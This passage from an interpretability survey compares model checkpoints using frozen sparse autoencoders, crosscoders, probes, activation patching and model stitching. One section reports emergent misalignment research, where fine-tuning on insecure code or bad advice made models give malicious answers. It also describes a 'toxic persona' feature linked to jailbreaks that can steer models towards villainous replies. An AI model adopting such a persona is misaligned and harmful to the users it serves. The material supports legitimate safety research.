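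In the example, selection is +0.6. If training also lowers the feature's activation on numbered answers from 2 to 1.5, transmission is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and the average rises only from 1 to 1.2. The split between selection and transmission depends on a convention. If we measured the change in representation on the old mix of answers instead of the new one, transmission would be −0.25 and selection +0.45, with the same total.

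Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters that was learning school mathematics by reinforcement learning. They followed 15 SAE features at layer 12. Five were more active in correct answers, five in wrong ones, and five had almost no relation to correctness. First they trained only the layers after layer 12, so the features' activations on any fixed text could not change and transmission was exactly zero. The features' average activations still changed. For the ten features related to correctness, the change predicted by the selection term at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual change.

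The next step was to train all the layers, which allowed transmission too. The average size of transmission was 55.2% of the observed change for features linked to correct answers, but only 2.1% for those linked to wrong answers. Average activations of the wrong-answer features would have shown large changes, almost entirely because the model wrote different answers.

The two terms can also work against each other. The researchers' first estimates for the early steps relied heavily on a few answers whose probability had changed a great deal, so they checked them by a more direct method. They let both versions of the model write answers, then used the original model to read both sets. The difference between the sets gives selection. Reading the new answers again with the retrained model gives transmission. For feature 27505, the first three training steps had these effects:

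| Run | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.097 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| 2 | +0.106 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
| 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

The retrained model wrote more of the text that activates this feature, but the feature responded less strongly to the same text. These changes partly offset each other, so the feature's average activation fell only slightly. Transmission alone doesn't show why the response weakened, because a frozen SAE gives a lower reading whether the model represents the content more weakly or in a different direction.

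## Learning one set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a separate direction for each feature in each model or checkpoint, whereas a frozen SAE has only one direction per feature. A crosscoder can therefore show whether a feature has weakened or changed direction. Researchers train it on all the versions at once, so each feature has the same index in every version and they don't have to match separate dictionaries afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024.

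### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through every version of a model and record the activations at one layer. If x_c is the activation of checkpoint c at some token, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c, but the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together, so there is only one list of feature activations, f. Column i of D_c is feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint c, written dᵢ(c). Training minimises

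L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ(c)‖

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations of every checkpoint. The second penalises each feature's activity, weighted by the length (norm) of its decoder vectors. An ordinary SAE usually fixes these lengths at one, but here they must vary because they measure how strongly a feature contributes at each checkpoint. Weighting the penalty by length makes fixed lengths unnecessary and pushes a decoder vector towards zero at any checkpoint where it doesn't help the reconstruction.

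For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm of a feature is

‖d(2)‖ / (‖d(1)‖ + ‖d(2)‖)

If the norms are 0.2 and 0.8, the result is 0.8, so the feature belongs mostly to the second checkpoint. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both. Its direction could still have turned by 90 degrees between them, so researchers have to compare the directions separately, using the cosine similarity of d(1) and d(2).

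### How shared features came to look new

A feature with a decoder norm near zero in one model is often still present in that model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. With the original L1 penalty, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model, because their base decoder vectors were at most a fifth as long as their chat ones. Most of these features were also present in the base model, but the penalty had hidden them there in two ways.

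The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose some content adds strength s to a model's activations whenever it is present, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount c of that strength. The loss for that model is (s − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, a strength of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.6, and a strength of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0. The crosscoder therefore gives a relative decoder norm of 1, when it should be 1/(1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71.

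The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two features for one shared concept. If the concept has activation α and is equally strong in both models, a single shared feature with a decoder norm of 1 for each model has a sparsity penalty of λα(1 + 1). A base-only feature and a chat-only feature together have the same penalty, λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1). Both versions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so using the shared feature doesn't lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

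To detect both problems, they ask how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the number β that minimises

Σₓ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(x)‖²

where the sum runs over tokens x and h(x) is the base model's activation. They repeat this with the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, and the chat model represents its content at strength 1 on all of them. If the base model represents it at strength 0.5 on 60 of them, the ratio is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Applying the same calculation to the crosscoder's output and to its error shows which problem occurred. After shrinkage, the missing content is in the base model's reconstruction error. After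 decoupling, other features have already rebuilt it.

The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active. This removes the pressure on decoder norms, and a concept that the crosscoder splits in two uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: apparently new features | False | BatchTopK: apparently new features | False |
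|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from each Gemma crosscoder. Of these, 301 of the BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 features, so BatchTopK did more than apply a stricter cut-off.

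The choice of penalty matters just as much for features that seem to disappear. The L1 crosscoder classed 1,437 features as base-only, which would suggest that chat training had erased them, but the BatchTopK crosscoder classed only five features that way.

### What survived the correction

Many of the remaining chat-only features had clear meanings. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions or to stereotypes about groups of people. Others responded to questions about the model's feelings, false statements by the user, or requests for a summary. About 40% fired mainly on the template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

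Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features help produce the chat model's behaviour. They added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the useful features, but relative norms did not. Over full replies, the part of the chat model's activations that each crosscoder failed to rebuild mattered at least as much as the part it rebuilt.

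BatchTopK has its own bias, towards finding that features persist. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-specific feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing features separately for each model, but this mostly produced more decoupling. Because of the bias, the count of five base-only features may underestimate what chat training removed, and the zeros in the table don't prove that medical or reasoning training added nothing new.

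The similarity between decoder directions also needs to be interpreted with caution. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. But both models' decoder vectors started from the same random values, which may have inflated the similarity. The same may have happened in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues.

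### Following features through pretraining

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They tested versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi".

They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, so they used checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus the final one at 286 billion. The OLMo checkpoints ranged from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, and the BLOOM checkpoints from 550 million to 341 billion. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features, covered two or three checkpoints, and used the L1 penalty.

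Decoder norms measure how strongly a feature contributes to the activations, which may have little to do with agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each feature's effect on the choice of verb. For a prompt x, let

m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is m after setting the feature to zero minus m before. It is positive if the feature supports the right answer. Because testing every feature separately would be slow, they estimated these effects with integrated gradients, the method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is then

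RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σₖ |IE(k)|

where the sum runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, its scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The scores ignore the sign, so they conceal that the feature has started to favour the wrong verb. They also leave out the overall size, and a feature with effects a hundred times smaller would get the same scores.

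To check the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at different checkpoints. The relative indirect effect predicted the ranking of these comparisons with an average correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. The relative decoder norm had lower average correlations, 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo.

The table shows the scores of some important features in Pythia.

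| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Newlines | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Early features mostly responded to particular words or word endings, and later ones to broader grammatical categories. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, even though accuracy had levelled off. OLMo showed a similar but slower shift. In BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, some features began in a single language. One feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que" mattered about equally at all three checkpoints (0.35, 0.32 and 0.32). Overlap between the features for English, French,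 Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and then rose by 341 billion. Hindi shared few features with these languages beyond those for punctuation.

Some of these apparent arrivals and departures may be artefacts of the L1 penalty. One OLMo feature for regular plural nouns mattered only at 4 billion tokens, and another with almost the same description mattered only at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one feature with another, but latent decoupling would produce the same pattern. Latent scaling could help distinguish the two explanations.

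### Did any features fade and return?

The "man" feature is the closest thing in these studies to learned content that disappears and comes back. It had large effects at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, but almost none at 4 billion. Bayazit and colleagues found few features with this pattern, and most of them were hard to interpret or responded to things like punctuation.

A rough formula helps to narrow down the explanations. The size of a feature's effect at a checkpoint is approximately

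f × |g·d|

where d is its decoder vector and g measures how sensitive the choice of verb is to each number in the activation. The crosscoder uses the same f at every checkpoint, so the dip must come from d or g.

If d is close to zero, the content may have faded, or the L1 penalty may have shrunk a weak but real contribution. Latent scaling on the activations from 4 billion tokens could distinguish these two cases, as could a new probe trained on those activations to separate "man" from other singular nouns. If d is still large, the model represented the content but later layers didn't use it to choose a verb, so only its use faded and returned.

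Another feature may also have done the same work at 4 billion tokens, and the newline example makes this plausible. The three-way crosscoder's newline feature had almost no effect at that checkpoint. But in a separate crosscoder for the 1 billion and 4 billion checkpoints, a feature for punctuation and newlines mattered only at 4 billion tokens, so the model evidently had not stopped using newlines. For "man", the two-checkpoint crosscoders support the decline but not the return. A feature for words beginning with "man" had just 10% of its combined effect at 4 billion tokens, but no "man" feature appears among the most important ones in the comparison of 4 billion with 286 billion.

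To be convincing, the same dip would have to appear in BatchTopK crosscoders with several seeds, and in actual ablations as well as estimated effects. The original study got good reconstruction with all three of its seeds, but this doesn't establish that the same features returned. Checkpoints just before and after 4 billion tokens would also help, because a real fade should appear in them too unless it was very brief. Finally, researchers should count how many features show an equally deep dip after shuffling the order of the checkpoints, because a few unusual histories are to be expected among 16,384 features.

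### Denser records of pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, 20 of them from the first 10,000 training steps. They found two main groups of features. The first group existed from random initialisation, dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. This is another case of features fading and returning, but these features existed before the model had learned anything. The second group began to form around step 1,000, and most of its features kept a substantial decoder norm for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

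Most lasting features turned sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were almost perpendicular. They turned more slowly after that. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so step 1,000 falls at about 2 billion tokens, between Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion. A dictionary frozen at the 1 billion checkpoint would probably have missed most of these features at 4 billion, but a crosscoder can keep tracking them.

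Different kinds of features also appeared in a sensible order. Features that responded to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

When a feature first affects the output may be later than when the model first represents its content. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the unembedding matrix, the last part of a model's readout, which turns the final activation h into a score for each token. A token's score is h·w, where w is its row in the matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

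Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

so it can change even if h stays the same. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Faster learning closed a similar gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

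The first checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' three-way comparison is step 512, after about 1 billion tokens. A feature that scores zero at that checkpoint may already be present but unable to influence the choice of verb. Indirect effects from such early checkpoints are therefore weak evidence of when a model learned something.

He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix, using each token's row in place of an activation. Their results show that a feature's history can depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but the figure was 0.02% when they refitted the crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the largest reorganisation was more stable, falling between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of their 21 Pythia crosscoders.

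### What a shared activation assumes

A crosscoder lets a feature's direction and strength differ between checkpoints, but not the pattern of tokens on which it fires. Of the five senses of "same", it assumes that the firing pattern persists. Suppose a model represents some content at strength 1 on two texts before further training, and afterwards only on the first. A single crosscoder feature with an activation of 1 on both texts has to fit this with one new decoder norm:

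| | Strength before | Strength after | Crosscoder's best fit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Text B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The feature appears to have weakened by half everywhere, although it has stayed the same on text A and disappeared from text B. The crosscoder could represent this change correctly with two features, a shared one for text A and an old-only one for text B. But the old-only feature would then suggest that the model had lost content it still represents on text A. Minder and colleagues accept that their crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

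The shared activation can also make a feature seem to have formed earlier than it did. Suppose that by the end of training a model has learned to recognise nouns for professions, and a feature fires on "doctor", "lawyer" and "engineer". An early checkpoint may represent these only as separate words. But if its activations for them have anything in common, a decoder vector at that checkpoint will improve the reconstruction, so the feature gets a positive norm there. Researchers label the feature from the one set of texts on which f is highest, so they describe it as a "profession" feature at both checkpoints.

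Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages a crosscoder from merging unrelated features, because sharing an activation between them would add noise to the reconstruction. This is reasonable, but merging related features that fire on many of the same tokens would add much less noise. They also checked decoder norms against linear probes, which is a better safeguard because researchers can fit a probe to each checkpoint on its own. To support a claim of persistence, the probe should predict the content from one checkpoint's activations, and its labels should come from the texts rather than from f. Otherwise, the probe may learn to predict a firing pattern that came from another checkpoint.

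### Which method to use

The three ways of comparing dictionaries make different assumptions, so the best choice depends on what is likely to have changed.

| | Frozen dictionary | Crosscoder | Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes stays the same | Direction | Firing pattern | Neither |
| What it can measure | Changes in firing | Changes in direction and strength | Both, for features that match |
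| New content | Has no entry of its own | Can have its own entry | Can have its own entry |
| Typical mistake | A feature that turned seems to have weakened | A feature that fires on fewer inputs seems to have weakened | A feature that the new dictionary missed seems to have vanished |

A frozen dictionary is the better choice after a light update, when feature directions have probably not rotated much and researchers want to know whether old features still fire on the same inputs. It is also the only one of the three methods that tests whether an existing monitor still works, and researchers can apply it to each new checkpoint without more training. The pooled SAE that Du and colleagues used is a compromise between a frozen dictionary and a crosscoder.

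A crosscoder is better for early pretraining, when most directions turn sharply, and for finding content that an old dictionary lacks. It has to be trained on all the checkpoints at once, so adding another means retraining it, and every checkpoint must process the same tokens. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one GPU for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three. It is safer to use BatchTopK and apply latent scaling to any feature that seems to belong to only one checkpoint.

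Matching separate dictionaries makes the fewest assumptions about the model, but it depends most on the SAEs being repeatable. It therefore suits claims about how much a whole set of features has changed, or about single features that reliably reappear under new seeds.

For a single feature, a crosscoder and a frozen dictionary work best together because their assumptions differ. A researcher could use the crosscoder to find the feature's direction at each checkpoint, then measure activity along that direction using only that checkpoint's activations. Comparing these measurements token by token across checkpoints would show whether the firing pattern had persisted, which the crosscoder assumes.

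## Testing whether a surviving feature still does the same work

A feature can keep its direction and firing pattern through further training and still affect the output differently. Its contribution to an output score is roughly f × (g·d), the formula used earlier for the "man" feature but with the sign kept. Here f is the feature's activation, and g·d is how strongly later layers read its decoder vector d. Training can change either factor:

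| | Activation f | Effect per unit, g·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| More active | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Read more strongly | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No longer read | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Read in reverse | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A frozen dictionary measures only f, so it would miss the changes in the last three rows. Researchers have to intervene on both versions of the model to detect them.

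### Four interventions on two versions of a model

Ablation sets the feature to zero in each version and measures the change in score, which gives the feature's whole contribution. The relative indirect effect, used earlier to follow features through pretraining, compares estimates of this contribution at several checkpoints. If ablation hurts the old version but not the new one, the new version no longer depends on the feature. But later layers may still be able to read it, since another component may have taken over its work.

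Steering adds the same multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations of both versions of the model. Because the researcher fixes the amount, the result measures g·d. It can show that later layers still respond to d, but not that the model ever activates the feature that strongly without steering.

Activation patching, used earlier to copy activations between prompts, can also compare two versions of a model. Researchers give both the same text and copy activations from one to the other. *Test, then Route* (2026) scores a patch by

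R = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

where each term is the model's preference for one answer over another. If the recipient's preference is −2, the donor's is 3 and the patched model's is 1, then R = 0.6. A patch that simply broke the model could also shift this preference, so *Test, then Route* counts an answer as changed only if the two answers still have at least 30% of the probability between them.

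Copying activations between models can itself disturb the computation. The arithmetic study *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by also copying the other model version's activations for the same problem and subtracting the effect of that copy.

A patch can also show that a recognisable structure isn't what changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's coordinates in its Fourier planes, which describe periodic patterns, into the base model. The base model's accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a low-dimensional part of the difference between the two models' activations instead raised it to 73.0%.

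Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces the method to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. Researchers usually train a small connecting layer to translate between the two halves, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists as a source of instability. Two checkpoints of one model often don't need this connecting layer because they descend from the same weights. Stitching them directly is the same as patching the whole residual stream at every token.

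Stitching can also test whether a change in the late layers depends on changes earlier in the network, as *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) does. If S(a, b) is the score with early layers from version a and late layers from version b, the dependence is

[S(new, new) − S(new, old)] − [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

With scores of 10, 6, 5 and 4, the new late layers add four points after the new early layers (10 − 6) but only one after the old ones (5 − 4). The difference is three points, so most of the new late layers' benefit depends on the new early layers' output.

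### A persona feature from before fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers got the same result by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a frozen dictionary to find out which features were responsible.

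They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model on pretraining text. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, and ranked features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

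The strongest was feature 10, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it fired most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German servicemen joking about their wartime attacks. In chat logs, it fired on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, especially those asking the model to play an unscrupulous character. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

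Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it answer like a comic-book villain, so its later layers could already turn this direction into bad behaviour before the harmful fine-tuning. Steering the misaligned models away from the persona suppressed their misalignment. Fine-tuning increased f, but we don't know whether it also changed g·d. Finding out would require steering the original and fine-tuned models by the same amount, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength to get the largest coherent effect.

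The feature's activity and the behaviour don't always go together. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was malicious, the feature's activity rose substantially while measured misalignment stayed at zero. Misalignment first appeared at a malicious share somewhere between 25% and 75%. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned replies with little activity in this feature, although many of their replies were also incoherent. The feature may therefore give early warning of misalignment, but it isn't the only cause.

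Further training quickly reversed the misalignment. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code was 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour and does less to undo the specific behaviour the model was first trained to produce.

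### Tracing the persona to pretraining text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice on the same subject, to cancel out changes due only to the subject. They then chose 25 to 39 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of what activates them.

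Steering with about one in five of the candidate features could induce misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the three models with a random baseline, features drawn at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect (0.06–0.20% on average, against 2.2–4.6% for the candidates). How much a feature's activation had increased didn't predict how well it steered the model.

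To find out what these features represent, Vetter and colleagues measured their average activation on a million web pages. The pages that activated them most included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. This evidence is correlational, since a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it. The models' training data is also secret, so the researchers used an open collection instead.

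Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the pages they had found. Training on a feature's top 1,000 pages increased its activity for 21 of 23 features, but human-written pages didn't produce coherent misalignment, even when lightly edited into answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0% misalignment. Both the content and the form of the examples therefore seem to matter. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than teach the model a new one.

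The evidence that the persona features existed before the harmful fine-tuning is strong, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added something else. A frozen dictionary has no entries for new features, so this method could only explain the change through old ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may degrade the model's ability to keep personas distinct, as well as shift the assistant towards a darker one.

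### The same information, read differently

A model can also keep representing a property well while its answers about it change. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations.

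Each model read German texts (300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries) and had to say whether a human or an AI had written them. Laubrock used d′, the measure used earlier for probes, to assess how well the answers separated the two groups. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative d′ means that the model leans towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't make d′ negative, because it reduces the lean towards "AI" equally for all texts.

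Probes at the last token of the prompt separated the texts well, with median d′ values of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for summaries. The d′ values for the models' own answers were often near zero or negative, such as −1.01 for the post-trained Qwen3 on the newspaper passages. The information the probes used was mostly ordinary wording and style, since a classifier using only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats.

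Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model answering at chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to 0.41. The average drop over three versions of the prompt was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three versions in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type. Many models gave nearly every text the same answer, so d′ mostly reflects how strongly they favoured that answer rather than how often they were right.

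Probes trained on either the base or the post-trained model and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth when applied to the tokens of the text. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. The comparison is less informative for the longer texts because most of those probes were at or near the maximum score. In four of the six families, for at least one kind of text, even newly trained probes did worse at the last token after post-training, so some information there had become harder to decode.

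### Where post-training changed the answers

OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the decline came during SFT, when d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. Laubrock then copied activations between the base and SFT versions at layer 16 of 32. The table shows the resulting d′ for Apertus.

| Where activations were copied | Base model receives SFT activations | SFT model receives base activations |
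|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. From layer 14 onwards, the difference between the versions was at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer. In lower layers, the text's own activations accounted for part of the difference in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2.

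Patching the tokens after the text transfers everything those tokens have already gathered from it. The patch shows where the difference lies at that depth, but not which computation produced it. Stitching pointed to weights much earlier in the network. With its first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, Apertus scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50. The patching and stitching results are compatible because the early layers process the question as well as the text, and can change what the question's tokens pick up.

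But −0.50 is worse than either original model's score, so the mixture must have produced some effect of its own. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models and tested them on judging whether factual statements were true, which SFT had hardly changed. The mixtures scored within or close to the range of the originals. The models were far better than chance at that task, though, and judgments near chance are probably easier to disturb.

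### When post-training repairs the readout

On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training often had the opposite effect. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in all the base models (the highest possible score was d′ = 4.54), but several of those models answered badly.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
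|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models seldom used either of the two permitted answers, so their scores are less reliable.

By about the middle of the network, copying only the activations at tokens after the statement was enough to transfer the repair in the four models that improved. In OLMo 2, however, SFT changed more than the readout. The SFT model's activations at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the repair at layer 12, and nearly as much (75%) when the statement came before the question. SFT had therefore changed how this model encodes a negated statement, even before the task appears in the prompt. In the other three models, the share transferred from the statement's tokens peaked at 19–45%.

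Laubrock suspected that the training examples determine whether post-training helps or harms a readout. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found none asking whether a human or an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some runs, added about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

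| Test texts | No added judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other news texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats. The model still had the information about the chats, since fresh probes scored 1.32 on them, compared with 1.42 before. The answers on chats got worse because the signs of AI authorship in news are misleading there. A probe fitted to news in the untouched base model scored −0.44 on the chats.

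After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The correlation was still 0.63 after controlling for a classifier based on word frequencies. The training with correct labels had made the answers follow a signal that the base model already represented, much as harmful fine-tuning seems to have done with the toxic persona. This result doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official post-training, because the run without added judgments didn't reproduce that decline.

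### Do interventions use the model's normal mechanism?

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push a model's activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But it may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and so produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

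In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to see whether researchers could detect when an intervention worked through them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from normal ones didn't help detect these interventions, and on a pronoun task two standard distance measures did worse than chance.

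A test of the later layers worked better. After an intervention, Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it occupies when the model normally gives that answer, and measured

(preference before restriction − preference after restriction) / typical preference

If the intervention produces a preference of 3, restriction cuts it to 0.5, and the typical preference is 4, the result is 0.63. A high value suggests that the answer depended on abnormal activity. The test identified planted pathways with an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

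The results from unmodified models are mostly reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% on one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had trained the intervention to find a working direction while excluding the directions that normally carry the answer. The risk therefore seems greatest when researchers optimise an intervention for its effect. Choosing ten features from 1,000 because they steer well is a mild form of such optimisation. Wang and colleagues' limit on incoherent answers guards against a broken model but not against a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen's test would be worth applying to the toxic persona feature.

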